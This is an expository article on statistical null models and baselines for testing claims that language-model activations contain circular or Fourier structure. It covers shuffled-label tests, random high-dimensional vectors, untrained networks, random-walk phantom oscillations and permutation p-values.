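# Null models and statistical baselines for Fourier and circular structure in neural network activations

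## What a claim of circular or Fourier structure says, and what a null model tests

A language model represents each word or number as a vector, a long list of numbers that changes from layer to layer. Interpretability researchers, who study how trained networks work, often treat these vectors as points in space and look for shapes among them. They have reported that the vectors for weekdays or months lie on a circle, and that the vectors for the integers rise and fall in a few regular waves, which a Fourier transform picks out. Either pattern can also appear for reasons unrelated to a circle inside the network, so such a finding needs a null model or a baseline. A null model generates data that lacks the claimed structure but keeps other stated properties of the real data. A baseline is the same measurement made on a simpler system.

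The standard example comes from *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud et al., 2024), which plots the part of GPT-2-small's layer 7 activations that concerns days of the week on a plane. The days form a ring in calendar order. The same picture could have appeared even if the model contained no circle. It could be due to chance, since seven points scattered around a centre always come in some order around it, and a researcher who tries many planes can keep the best one. The days might instead lie along a bent line, with Monday at one end and Sunday at the other, whose ends come close together in the plot. An untrained copy of the network might also produce a ring through the way it mixes its inputs. Or the ring may already be present in the training text, so that any method that counts which words occur together would recover it.

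### The matrix, the plane and the spectrum

The seven weekday vectors make a table, the activation matrix, with N = 7 rows (one per item) and d columns (one per dimension of the vector). Number the rows from 0 to N − 1 in item order, here calendar order, and write $x_n$ for row n and $\bar{x}$ for the average row. The total variance between items is the mean squared distance from that average:

$$V=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=0}^{N-1}\lVert x_n-\bar{x}\rVert^2$$

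Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which the rows vary most, then the direction at right angles to it that captures the most remaining variance, and so on. Each direction, or component, accounts for a share of V, and the shares add up to one. Researchers can't view several hundred dimensions at once, so they plot two components and discard the rest. The two need not be the top two. Engels and colleagues saw their rings most clearly in components 2 and 3, because component 1 mostly tracked how strongly the items were active. PCA does not use the order of the items, so swapping the labels of Tuesday and Friday leaves the dots where they were.

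The discrete Fourier transform does depend on order. It runs down each column of the matrix and measures how much of a wave with k full cycles the column contains. With the scaling that Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, use for number tokens, the transform and the power at frequency k are

$$F_k=\frac{1}{\sqrt{N}}\sum_{n=0}^{N-1}x_n\,e^{-2\pi i kn/N},\qquad P_k=\lVert F_k\rVert^2=\sum_{j=1}^{d}\bigl|F_k^{(j)}\bigr|^2$$

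where j runs over the columns. The list of powers is the Fourier spectrum. A frequency of k corresponds to a period of N/k items, so among the integers 0 to 999 a period of 10 sits at k = 100.

Power and variance are the same quantity in different units, and the proof takes two steps. The transform is a unitary change of basis, a kind of rotation, so it preserves total squared length and the powers over all k sum to $\sum_n\lVert x_n\rVert^2$. At k = 0 the wave is flat, which gives $F_0=\sqrt{N}\,\bar{x}$ and $P_0=N\lVert\bar{x}\rVert^2$. Subtracting that term leaves

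$$\sum_{k=1}^{N-1}P_k=\sum_{n=0}^{N-1}\lVert x_n\rVert^2-N\lVert\bar{x}\rVert^2=NV$$

Each non-zero frequency therefore accounts for a share of the variance. For real-valued data, the powers at k and N − k are equal and describe the same wave, so the share of frequency k is $2P_k/(NV)$. When N is even, the highest frequency, k = N/2, is equal to N − k, so its power is counted only once and its share is $P_k/(NV)$. For the seven days of the week, the non-zero frequencies are one, two and three cycles per week, and their shares sum to one.

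Three artificial arrangements of the days of the week show how to interpret the share of variance at each frequency. If the days sit at the corners of a regular heptagon in calendar order, all the variance is at frequency 1. If consecutive days are instead two corners apart, the points form the same heptagon, but all the variance is at frequency 2. If the days are equally spaced along a straight line, there is no cycle, but frequency 1 still has 66% of the variance. The power at frequency k is then proportional to $1/\sin^2(\pi k/7)$, which is about 5.31, 1.64 and 1.05 for the three frequencies, so frequency 1 has 5.31 out of 8.00.

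### Four claims that are often run together

The claim that items lie in cyclic order is about their labels. For weekdays, it means that going around the points gives the days in calendar order. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, checked this without choosing a plane. They averaged activity over many prompts to get one vector per day, then looked for the shortest closed route through the seven averages in the full space. The route followed the calendar for every ring they fitted. This is good evidence about order but not about shape, since seven points along a gently curved, open arc have the same shortest route. The shortest tour of points on a convex curve follows the curve and then jumps back across the gap. The order also doesn't show what lies between the days. Gupta and colleagues found that the weekday vectors behave more like seven separate states than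 like stops on a continuous ring.

The claim that one frequency dominates is about its share of the variance, and the obvious baseline is the average share under random labels. Shuffling makes every pair of positions alike on average, so the expected power is equal at all six non-zero frequencies, and each of the three waves has an expected share of one third. The straight line has 66% of its variance at frequency 1, about double that baseline, although it contains no cycle. A high share at frequency 1 is therefore weak evidence for a circle until it has been compared with the share in other equally smooth sequences. Frequency 1 can even hold all the variance without there being a ring. This happens if the days move out and back along a single direction as a cosine, which puts Tuesday exactly on top of Sunday. A circle needs a cosine and a sine of similar size in two different directions.

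The claim that a few frequencies dominate mostly concerns long sequences such as the integers. Fu and colleagues define a spike in these sequences as a visible peak relative to neighbouring frequencies, so a spike can hold only a small share of the total variance. With 1,000 items, a random ordering gives each paired frequency 2/999 of the variance on average, or about 0.2%. A frequency with twenty times that power would stand out on a plot but hold only 4% of the variance. The peaks also may not come from the network, since Fu and colleagues found peaks at the same periods in raw counts of how often each number occurs in the training text.

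The claim that *the model uses the circle* has to be tested by changing the activity and observing the output, as in activation patching. Engels and colleagues gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". They replaced the model's position in the circular plane with that of another day and set everything outside the plane to its average. In early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the whole layer did. But Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that the closely related Llama-3.1-8B does not get its answers by moving around such a circle. Asked for the month six months after August, it computes 6 + 8 = 14 with the mechanism it uses for ordinary addition, and only later converts 14 into February. When they transplanted the internal sum from a plain addition prompt into a months prompt, the model named the corresponding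 month about as reliably as it normally answers such questions. The two results are compatible because the circle can encode which day or month the question names while the arithmetic happens elsewhere and in another format. A claim that the model uses the circle therefore needs to specify the step in which it does so.

### Five comparisons

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a neuroscience demonstration in which a standard analysis of brain scans found signs of social emotion in a dead fish. The paper's general recipe is a null model that preserves the properties of a network's architecture but disrupts the mechanism under study. What the null model preserves matters as much as what it disrupts, because rejecting it rules out only the explanations it contains. Five comparisons cover most of the literature on circles and spectra.

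| Comparison | What it keeps | What it destroys |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled order: the real vectors with their item labels permuted | Every vector, every distance, the PCA plot without its labels | The link between vectors and item order, including smoothness |
| Random vectors: independent draws in place of the real ones | The number of items and dimensions | All relations between items |
| Untrained network: the same architecture with random weights | Architecture, inputs, the whole method of measurement | Everything the weights acquired in training |
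| Smoothness-matched surrogate: artificial sequences | The similarity of neighbouring items | Any built-in cycle or preferred frequency |
| Data statistics: counts from the training text | Word frequencies or co-occurrences | The network itself |

Shuffling is a suitable test of the claim about cyclic order, and it takes little compute. It is a poor test of whether one frequency dominates for a reason beyond smoothness, because a shuffled sequence is jagged and almost any smooth sequence will score higher. The surrogate is a better test of that claim. Random vectors address an earlier concern, that a few points in many dimensions will appear to have structure once a researcher has chosen a plane to plot them in.

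An untrained network can be a much stricter baseline than chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a test with BERT, an older language model, in which linear probes (simple classifiers trained on the model's activations) classified film reviews as positive or negative. The probes beat random guessing by a wide margin at every layer, but at no layer was their accuracy statistically distinguishable from the accuracy obtained with 100 copies of BERT whose weights had been freshly randomized. The same problem applies to tests for circular structure, although this task involved none. A network with random weights still preserves much of the information in its input, and a measurement on the trained network includes that contribution unless researchers subtract it.

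Data statistics work differently from the other four. A match between the network and the text shows where the circle could have come from, not that the circle is an illusion. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) derive circular arrangements for cyclic time from low-order correlations in text. Their proof covers word embeddings, which are vectors learned from co-occurrence alone, and they find that its predictions also hold for larger models. On that account, the circle is real and the network did learn it, but the match weakens the inference that the network must have built the circle in order to calculate with it.

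None of the five can show that a model uses the structure, because they all concern where the vectors lie. A patching experiment needs its own controls. When Gupta and colleagues tested whether moving activations along the weekday ring changes the hour a model predicts, they also moved them the same distance in a random direction perpendicular to the ring. Both moves had almost no effect.

### From a comparison to a p-value

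To turn a comparison into a test, choose a statistic T, such as the variance share at frequency 1, and compute it on the real data and on B datasets generated under the null model. The p-value, the probability under the null model of a result at least as extreme as the real one, is then

$$p=\frac{1+\#\{b:\,T_b\ge T_{\text{real}}\}}{B+1}$$

The extra 1 counts the real dataset. If the null model is true, the real dataset is one more draw from it and is equally likely to take any rank among the B + 1 datasets. *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* (Phipson and Smyth, 2010) shows that without the extra 1, the p-value is zero with probability 1/(B + 1) even when the null model is true. In the paper's genetics example, a laboratory that tests 30,000 genes with 1,000 permutations each gets about 30 p-values of exactly zero by chance, and no later correction can make them nonzero.

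The smallest p-value the formula can give is also limited to 1/(B + 1), where B is the number of simulated datasets. This is about 0.048 for 20 datasets and 0.0099 for 100. More simulations lower this minimum, unless the items have too few distinct orders. Seven weekdays allow 7! = 5,040 relabellings, but starting the week on another day or reversing it changes neither the cyclic order nor the power at any frequency. The relabellings therefore fall into groups of 14, leaving 360 distinct cases. No shuffled-order test of these properties can give a p-value below 1/360, or 0.0028, however clear the ring is. Repeated draws from so few cases also break the conditions under which the formula is exact. According to *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014), the random permutations must come from different groups, and none can come from the group that contains the original order. With only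 360 cases, it is simpler to enumerate them all and count the real order as one of them.

This assumes that the researcher looked at only one picture. Suppose someone inspects four planes in each of 32 layers, 128 pictures in all, and reports any in which the days run in calendar order. With random labels, each picture has a 1 in 360 chance of success, and if the pictures were independent, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − (359/360)^128, or about 30%. Neighbouring layers resemble each other, so the true figure is probably lower, but still far above the 0.3% chance for a single picture. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a real example of the same error. It correlated the principal components of every layer of a randomly initialized BERT with the sentiment of 300 film-review sentences, and a number of combinations passed the usual significance threshold of 0.05.

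Engels and colleagues scored 1,000 clusters of GPT-2 features on up to four planes each, using measures of how strongly a cluster's points resist being split into simpler parts. The weekday, month and year clusters, which they had already picked out by eye, ranked 9th, 28th and 15th. Under an alternative ranking, the month cluster fell to 105th. These ranks compare the rings with other clusters in the same network, but those clusters were not built to be free of circles, so the ranks are not p-values.

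The crudest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of looks. For weekdays, the smallest possible p-value is 1/360, so at a threshold of 0.05 even perfect calendar order cannot remain significant after more than 0.05 × 360 = 18 looks. A better option is to make the search part of the statistic. For every relabelling, the test applies the same new labels to all layers, reruns the whole search over layers, planes and frequencies, and keeps the best score. The best score under the real labels is then compared with these best scores. Because every layer gets the same labels, the resemblance between neighbouring layers is the same on both sides of the comparison.

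## Random vectors: how a few points in many dimensions can be drawn as a circle

Suppose we label seven random vectors Monday to Sunday. Each has 4,096 numbers, the width of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The vectors are unrelated, so any ring that appears among them is produced by the method.

Each vector's squared length is a sum of 4,096 terms that average 1, so its length is close to 64. The inner product of two different vectors averages 0 with a standard deviation of 64, so the angle between them is 90 degrees, give or take about one. Every pair is therefore about 90.5 apart, with a spread of about 1. The seven points nearly form a regular simplex, a shape in which all points are equally far from one another. *The Remarkable Simplicity of Very High Dimensional Data* (2008) cites a theorem of Hall, Marron and Neeman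 that, under some conditions, a fixed number of points approaches this shape as the number of dimensions grows. The other six days are therefore all about equally far from Tuesday, and all 360 closed routes through the points have nearly the same length. The shortest route follows the order of the week only by chance.

### A perfect heptagon in any order

The seven vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the other six. For random vectors in 4,096 dimensions this holds with probability one. Now take Monday's vector and subtract the part of it that lies in the space spanned by the other six. Something must remain, because Monday would otherwise be a weighted sum of them, and the remainder is at right angles to all six. Rescaled, it gives a direction $r_0$ whose inner product with Monday's vector is 1 and with every other day's vector is 0. Each day n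 has such a direction $r_n$. Let $c_n$ be the corner of a regular heptagon where day n is supposed to go, and build the linear map

$$W=\sum_{n=0}^{6}c_n r_n^{\top},\qquad\text{so that}\qquad Wx_m=\sum_{n=0}^{6}c_n\,(r_n\cdot x_m)=c_m$$

W maps every day exactly onto its corner. Assigning the days to the corners in a different order, such as Monday, Friday, Tuesday, Sunday and so on, and rebuilding W still gives zero error. The same construction works for up to 4,096 independent vectors, or 4,097 if the map also has a constant term. It would fit random vectors labelled 0 to 999 equally well onto a circle with a period of 10, 7 or 13.

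W hardly stretches the space to produce the heptagon. Because the vectors are nearly at right angles, $r_n$ is close to $x_n/4096$, and the two rows of W are nearly perpendicular and equal in length. The heptagon is therefore almost an ordinary projection of the seven points onto a plane, with a radius of $64\sqrt{2/7}$, or about 34. In a plane chosen at random, the same vectors would form a shapeless scatter about 1.4 from the centre.

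Statisticians know the hazard from projection pursuit, which searches high-dimensional data for projections that look interesting. Bickel, Kur and Nadler (2018), in *Projection pursuit in high dimensions*, studied pure Gaussian noise and showed that when the dimensions far outnumber the points, for any distribution, some projection of the data approximates it. An older result holds that most projections of such data look like a bell curve. *Kurtosis-based projection pursuit for matrix-valued data* (2021) points out that the two results are compatible, because a search can find the few projections that don't. Grozavescu and Girolami (2026), in *Search Dimension in Unlabeled Projection Pursuit*, give an exact version for an even number n of points. If there are at least n − 1 dimensions of pure noise, some direction within them splits the sample into two perfect clumps of equal size.

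The same freedom affects linear probes that sort items into two classes. A theorem of Thomas Cover's from 1965, which Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, derives by induction, counts how many two-class labellings of N points in d dimensions a flat boundary through the origin can separate:

$$C(N,d)=2\sum_{k=0}^{d-1}\binom{N-1}{k}$$

The points must be in general position, as random points are. For seven points in a plane, 14 of the 128 possible labellings are separable. In 4,096 dimensions all 128 are, and even with 8,192 points half of all labellings remain separable. Perfectly separating a thousand numbers into odd and even is therefore not evidence about parity if the probe is tested on the same numbers it was fitted to.

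### What to leave out of the fit

Leaving one day out of the fit shows that the circle comes from the fitting. If we fit W to Monday through Saturday and apply it to Sunday, Sunday lands only about $\sqrt{6}/64$, or 4%, of a radius from the centre. Sunday's vector is nearly at right angles to the other six, so each of their corners enters the result with a random weight of about 1/64. If the map includes a constant term, Sunday lands close to the average of the six fitted corners, which is a sixth of a radius from the centre, on the side opposite Sunday's corner. A score based only on angle would then mark all seven days wrong when each is left out in turn, which is worse than guessing.

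Leaving out *prompts* instead of days doesn't test for circular structure. Suppose each day's random vector appears in a hundred prompts, with independent noise added each time. A map fitted to half of the prompts will put the other half close to the right corners, because it was fitted to all seven days. A map fitted to a scrambled calendar will do just as well. Good accuracy on new prompts therefore shows that the network's activations distinguish the seven days, which is also true of random vectors.

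The random labels in a control experiment raise the same issue. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, asked how much of a probe's accuracy comes from its own capacity to learn. Their control task gives each word a random label that stays the same wherever the word occurs, so a probe can solve it only by memorizing the labels. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability methods, still presents it as the baseline for probes. Hewitt and Liang found linear probes more selective than small neural networks on part-of-speech tagging. But with only seven weekdays, even a linear map can fit the days in any order. The matching control puts the days in a scrambled order that stays fixed across prompts, and the map fits this order as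 well as the real one, so its selectivity is zero. If a researcher instead shuffles the labels from prompt to prompt, each day will carry many different labels and the probe will fail on new prompts. The real labels will then look far better, but this again shows only that the days are distinguishable.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) runs controls at two levels for this reason. Its probes predict which states, taken from a model's written-out reasoning, will lead to a right answer when patched into another run. Among early states, those at earlier positions in the chain do so more often, so a probe could score well by recognizing position alone. One control gives all states at a position the same random label. The other shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, and all 50 probes at the layers used in the main analysis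 scored higher than this control.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that the best a model can do on a control task is to memorize the words in its training data and guess the most frequent label for the rest. Random labels therefore measure memorization, and a separate test is needed to check whether the fit extends to new items. Fu and colleagues ran such a test with a circular probe, a linear map fitted to place each number on a circle by its last digit. On numbers not used to fit it, the probe reached 84% accuracy for a model trained on nine-digit addition and 11% for one trained on three-digit addition. Guessing gives 10%. *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (2024) applied circular digit probes to numbers spelled out as words, a format absent from the data used to fit them.

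A shape can also score better than its rivals but only slightly better than shuffled labels. *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling* (Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues, 2025) computes ideal positions on a chosen shape, fits a linear map to them, and compares distances between held-out points with the ideal distances. The mismatch is the stress S, and the paper reports −log S, so higher is better. For calendar dates, the circle beat shuffled labels by 0.93 to 2.08 in three models. For times of day, the circle was the best of seven shapes in Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-3B but beat shuffled labels by only 0.22 and 0.07.

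The shuffled scores there were 0.99 and 0.98, about what placing held-out points at random on a unit circle would give. Random pairs of points on the circle have a mean squared distance of 2 and a mean distance of 4/π, so each of two unrelated placements contributes 1 − (4/π)²/2 = 0.19 to S, which gives S = 0.38 and −log S = 0.97. Tiblias and colleagues acknowledge that the end of these prompts shows no well-organized structure, although the token for the time itself shows a clear circle. They also warn that such supervised fits can overfit. Their fit includes a small penalty on large weights, but a penalty of that size would shrink the heptagon fitted to the seven random vectors by only about 0.002%.

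The held-out-day test can succeed for most days even when the days don't form a closed circle. Suppose each day's vector is the previous day's plus a random step, with no constraint that Sunday end up near Monday. A held-out Wednesday then lands midway between the corners for Tuesday and Thursday, at exactly the right angle. Tuesday through Saturday all pass this way, while Monday and Sunday fail because each is at an end of the sequence and lands on its neighbour's corner. Five correct days out of seven are therefore strong evidence against unrelated vectors but little evidence for a closed circle.

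### How much variance chance provides

A researcher can also fit in the opposite direction, predicting the vectors from their positions in the calendar. The researcher chooses p functions of position, such as a cosine and a sine, and measures how much of the variance in the vectors they explain. Fitted helices for numbers are of this type. High dimension alone cannot make such a fit perfect, and a short calculation gives the share of variance it is expected to explain under shuffling.

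Let y be one column of the activation matrix with its mean removed, and let q be one of the p functions, with mean 0 and length 1. Choose the functions at right angles to each other, so that their contributions add up. Under a random shuffle, the average of $y_i^2$ is $\lVert y\rVert^2/N$. Because the entries of y sum to zero, the average of $y_iy_j$ for two different positions is $-\lVert y\rVert^2/(N(N-1))$. The entries of q also sum to zero and their squares sum to 1, so their products over all pairs of different positions sum to −1. Therefore

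$$\mathbb{E}\,(q\cdot y)^2=\frac{\lVert y\rVert^2}{N}+\frac{\lVert y\rVert^2}{N(N-1)}=\frac{\lVert y\rVert^2}{N-1},\qquad \mathbb{E}\,R^2=\frac{p}{N-1}$$

where $R^2$ is the explained fraction of the variance, summed over all columns. Ten functions explain about 10% of the variance of 100 shuffled items, and 91% of the variance of twelve.

A single frequency uses two functions, a cosine and a sine, so its expected share is 2/(N − 1). This is one third for seven items, as given earlier, 18% for twelve and 2% for a hundred. Independent random vectors have the same expected share, because shuffling them doesn't change their distribution. In 4,096 dimensions, each individual set also stays very close to this value. For seven vectors, the share at frequency 1 averages 33.3%, with a standard deviation of 0.4 percentage points. The perfect heptagon therefore captures about a third of the vectors'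 variance.

This null is easy to reject because its distribution is so narrow. A share of 36% would be more than six standard deviations too high, and even a slight resemblance between neighbouring days could produce it. Real weekday vectors still spread across several dimensions. *Context Is King* (2026) measures their effective dimension, the number of equally strong components that would give the same spread, at 4.8 and 5.0 in two models, compared with almost 6 for seven random vectors and 2 for a flat circle.

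### How often the order comes out right by luck

If the researcher instead chooses the plane without using the labels, as PCA does, the calendar order can fail to appear, so its appearance is some evidence. The strength of that evidence depends on the number of distinct cyclic orders. Just as the weekday relabellings fall into groups of 14, the N! relabellings of N items fall into groups of 2N. This leaves (N − 1)!/2 distinct orders, which is 360 for seven items and 19,958,400 for twelve. Perfect order among months is therefore much stronger evidence than perfect order among weekdays.

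A chance match is more likely if the researcher accepts more than one frequency. For the seven days of the week, a researcher may accept any of three frequencies, which place consecutive days one, two or three corners apart. These give three different cyclic orders, so the chance of a match rises from 1 in 360 to 3 in 360, or 1 in 120. For the twelve months, only frequencies 1 and 5 keep all twelve corners distinct, so the chance doubles to 2 in 19,958,400, or about one in ten million.

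Searching over many groups of items matters much more. Among a thousand independent groups of seven random vectors, each with one plane and one expected order, about 2.8 will match by chance on average, and the probability of at least one match is 1 − (359/360)^1000, or 94%. If a match at any of the three frequencies counts, the expected number rises to 8.3 and at least one match is almost certain. A thousand groups of twelve have about a 1 in 20,000 chance of producing a match at frequency 1. After correction for a thousand groups, perfect order at frequency 1 is significant at the 0.05 level only if the group has at least nine items. Nine items have 20,160 cyclic orders, which gives a corrected p-value of 0.0496.

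## Random walks and other smooth sequences: sine waves without a cycle

The days that passed most of the held-out-day test formed a random walk, with each day a random step away from the day before. A random walk is the simplest model of a sequence in which neighbours resemble each other. It has no preferred frequency, but its principal components are sine waves, and when the walk has many dimensions they are the same waves every time.

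Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, worked out why. Researchers had been running PCA on the path a network's parameters take during training and plotting the first few components. They saw simple curves, with most of the variance in the first two components. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein asked what the same plot would look like for a random walk.

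### From random steps to waves

Let $x_n=x_{n-1}+\xi_n$, where the steps $\xi_n$ are independent, with mean zero and expected squared length 1. PCA normally starts from the d × d covariance matrix. The N × N matrix G of inner products between the centred items has the same non-zero eigenvalues, and each of its eigenvectors gives one component's value at every item, up to scale. When d is much larger than N, the random steps are nearly at right angles to one another, so G hardly depends on which steps were drawn.

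Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein recover the steps from the walk X by writing SX = R, where R holds the random steps and S has 1s on its diagonal and −1s just below. Because $RR^\top$ is close to the identity matrix, $XX^\top$ is close to $(S^\top S)^{-1}$. The matrix $S^\top S$ has 2 on the diagonal and −1 on either side of it, except in one corner, so each row is almost the row above shifted one place to the right. A matrix is circulant if each row is exactly the row above shifted this way, with the last entry wrapping around to the front. The eigenvectors of a circulant matrix are Fourier modes, because shifting a wave by one place changes only its phase.

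The eigenvalues of G are

$$\lambda_k=\frac{1}{2-2\cos(\pi k/N)}\approx\frac{N^2}{\pi^2k^2}$$

where the approximation holds for k much smaller than N. Since the sum of $1/k^2$ over all k is $\pi^2/6$, component k holds a share of $6/(\pi^2k^2)$ of the variance.

The circulant argument hides one detail. A true circulant matrix would give $2\pi k/N$ inside the cosine, and its eigenvalues would come in equal pairs. It describes a walk that returns to its start, as Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein remark in a footnote. The formula above is nevertheless exact for the open walk. Let D be the matrix that subtracts each item from the next, so that DX contains only the random steps. G is then the inverse of $D^\top D$, apart from the constant direction that centring removes. Try the wave $u_n=\cos(\pi k(n+\tfrac12)/N)$. The cosine addition formula gives

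$$2u_n-u_{n-1}-u_{n+1}=\bigl(2-2\cos(\pi k/N)\bigr)\,u_n$$

and the offset of one half makes the equation hold at both ends of the sequence too. Component k therefore makes k half-cycles from the first item to the last. Component 1 falls steadily from one end to the other, and component 2 falls and rises again.

The first component holds 61% of the variance and the second 15%, or 76% together, which Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein round to about 80%. The first twelve components hold 95%. When they tested the theory on a walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions, the plotted components closely matched the predicted curves. The result holds if the steps average zero, have finite variance and spread over many more directions than there are steps, even if they are not Gaussian or are larger in some directions than in others. Adding momentum, so that each step partly continues the last, leaves the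 shares unchanged in the limit of a long walk.

### The curves on the plot

The size of a component is the square root of its eigenvalue, so component 2 has half the amplitude of component 1. If θ runs from 0 to π along the walk, the two coordinates are $a\cos\theta$ and $\tfrac{a}{2}\cos2\theta$. They trace a Lissajous curve, which is a curve whose coordinates are waves of different frequencies. Because $\cos2\theta=2\cos^2\theta-1$, the curve is a piece of the parabola $y=x^2/a-a/2$. It looks like an arc, or a horseshoe if the plotting software stretches the vertical axis.

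Seven days placed by this formula run around the centre of the plot in calendar order and cover 231 of the 360 degrees. The PCA plot of a random walk in 4,096 dimensions will therefore almost always show perfect calendar order. The shortest closed route through the days in the full space, which is the test Gupta and colleagues used on weekdays, will almost always follow calendar order too. In a random walk, the distance between two days grows as the square root of the number of steps between them. If one step has length 1, the calendar route has length $6+\sqrt6=8.45$, and the next shortest of the 360 routes has length 8.65. The 1 in 360 chance of perfect order applies to unrelated vectors, so finding perfect order does not rule out a smooth sequence.

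The plot of components 2 and 3 is more misleading. The curve crosses itself, so the middle two thirds of the walk form a closed loop and the two ends stick out as tails. With only seven points, the tails are hard to recognize, and the days appear as a ring in calendar order, except that Monday and Sunday are swapped.

### Any smooth sequence

Smooth sequences other than random walks can also have principal components that look like sine waves. Suppose the inner product between two items depends only on how far apart they are in the sequence. The matrix of inner products, G, is then constant along each diagonal. If the sequence is long, G is nearly circulant, so its eigenvectors are approximately waves. When neighbours are similar, slow waves explain more of the variance than fast ones, so PCA ranks them first.

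Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein also studied a walk with a fading memory, in which each step includes a pull of strength α towards the origin. With α = 0 it is the ordinary random walk, and with α = 1 it is a set of independent random vectors. In between, the eigenvalues are roughly

$$\lambda_k\approx\left[\frac{4\pi^2k^2(1-\alpha)}{N^2}+\alpha^2\right]^{-1}$$

With 1,000 items and α = 0.1, an item's influence fades over about ten places. The two terms in the bracket are equal near k = 17, and frequencies well below that have nearly equal power. Frequency 1 then holds about 4% of the variance. This is far below the 61% it holds in the ordinary walk but still roughly twenty times the average for shuffled items, so even a short memory is enough to exceed the shuffled-order null.

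### Open walks and closed walks

Now require the walk to return to its start, so that one more step after Sunday leads back to Monday. The matrix is then exactly circulant, and the eigenvalues of G are

$$\lambda_k=\frac{1}{2-2\cos(2\pi k/N)}$$

The values at k and N − k are equal, and each such pair corresponds to a sine and a cosine of the same frequency. In the closed walk, these have equal variance and point in different directions, so plotting one against the other gives a circle. Park (2024), in *Physical meaning of principal component analysis for classical lattice systems*, finds a similar link between PCA and the discrete Fourier transform in physical systems that look the same from every site of a regular grid.

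The share of the first pair follows from the eigenvalues. For large N, $\lambda_k$ is about $N^2/(4\pi^2k^2)$ and occurs twice, so the total variance, in the same units, is

$$2\cdot\frac{N^2}{4\pi^2}\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\frac{1}{k^2}=\frac{N^2}{2\pi^2}\cdot\frac{\pi^2}{6}=\frac{N^2}{12}$$

The first pair contributes $N^2/(2\pi^2)$, or $6/\pi^2$ (61%) of the total. A loop built from random steps, with no tendency to be round, therefore looks like a ring that explains 61% of the variance. The figure is slightly higher for short sequences, which matters when setting a threshold for weekdays or months.

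This is also the share that component 1 alone holds in the open walk, and the two sequences have the same average Fourier spectrum. Subtracting each item from the next, and the last from the first, multiplies the power at frequency k by $4\sin^2(\pi k/N)$. In the closed walk, these differences are random steps constrained only to add up to zero, so their expected power is equal at every non-zero frequency. In the open walk, each step appears once at its own position and once, with the opposite sign, in the jump from the last item back to the first. The total power of these N − 1 pairs is the same at every non-zero frequency. The differences along an evenly spaced straight line are all equal except for one large jump back, which also gives equal power at every non-zero frequency. In all three cases, the power of the original sequence is therefore proportional to $1/\sin^2(\pi k/N)$.

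For seven items, this produces the 66% share at frequency 1 found earlier for the straight line. The two walks have the same expected share. The table gives approximate values for long sequences with many more dimensions than items.

| Sequence | Share at frequency 1 | Component 1 | Component 2 | Plot of components 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent random vectors | 2/N | 1/N | 1/N | Scatter |
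| Evenly spaced straight line | 61% | 100% | 0% | Line |
| Open random walk | 61% | 61% | 15% | Arc |
| Closed random walk | 61% | 30% | 30% | Ring |
| Perfect circle | 100% | 50% | 50% | Ring |

The share at frequency 1 cannot distinguish the line, the arc and the loop. With 1,000 items, all three have about 300 times the shuffled average, so each would be highly significant in a shuffled-order test. The ratio of the first two components does distinguish them, because it is about 4 to 1 for the open walk and 1 to 1 for the closed one. A simpler check is the distance between the two ends. The expected squared distance from Sunday to Monday is six times that between other neighbouring days if the walk through the week is open, and the same if it is closed.

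Unlike a ring drawn from an open walk, which is an illusion, the ring from a closed walk is evidence of a real property of the data, namely that the sequence returns to where it began.

### Phantom oscillations

Neuroscientists face the same problem with recordings of brain activity, which change smoothly over time. In *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis*, Shinn (2023) named the waves and traced them to smoothness and to shifts between observations. In their commentary *Why the simplest explanation isn’t always the best*, Dyer and Kording (2023) compare the effect of smoothness to a low-pass filter, which keeps the slow waves in a signal and discards the fast ones. Very different signals can have similar slow waves, so very different datasets can have similar principal components. Dyer and Kording illustrate this loss of information with a cloud of points, a set of separate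 clusters and the outline of a dinosaur, which all have the same principal components.

Shifts produce waves in a different way. *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* considers neurons that all respond with the same bump of activity, z(t), but at slightly different times. If neuron i has strength $a_i$ and is shifted by a small amount $\tau_i$, its response is

$$a_iz(t+\tau_i)\approx a_iz(t)+a_i\tau_iz'(t)$$

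PCA would need only one component to describe every neuron if there were no shifts. Shifts add a second component shaped like the slope of the bump, and larger shifts add a third shaped like its curvature, and so on. The bump never crosses zero, its slope crosses once and its curvature crosses twice, so the components look like increasingly fast oscillations. The paper suggests that this artefact may have affected its own analysis of a memory task, where the second and third decision components resembled the first and second derivatives of the leading one. The neurons in that analysis came from different recording sessions, and the timing of their responses varied.

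The same mathematics applies to the radio pulses of rotating stars. According to *Characterizing the effects of pulse shape changes on pulsar timing precision* (2024), if a pulse varies only in its arrival time, its leading component is proportional to its slope. Later components cross zero more often, mainly because each must be orthogonal to all earlier ones.

Shifts can also create equal pairs of waves, and therefore a ring. Konstantin (2012) generated one jagged signal from 50 random values, made 1,000 copies, shifted each by a random amount with the end wrapping around to the beginning, and ran PCA on the result. The components were sine and cosine waves, although the original signal contained no regular oscillation. They arise because the wrap-around makes the covariance matrix circulant for any signal when all shifts are equally likely. In a network, neurons with identical response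 curves centred on different weekdays, evenly spread around the week, would likewise give a ring. The cycle would be real, but it would come from the even coverage of the week, and no neuron would need to compute a sine or cosine.

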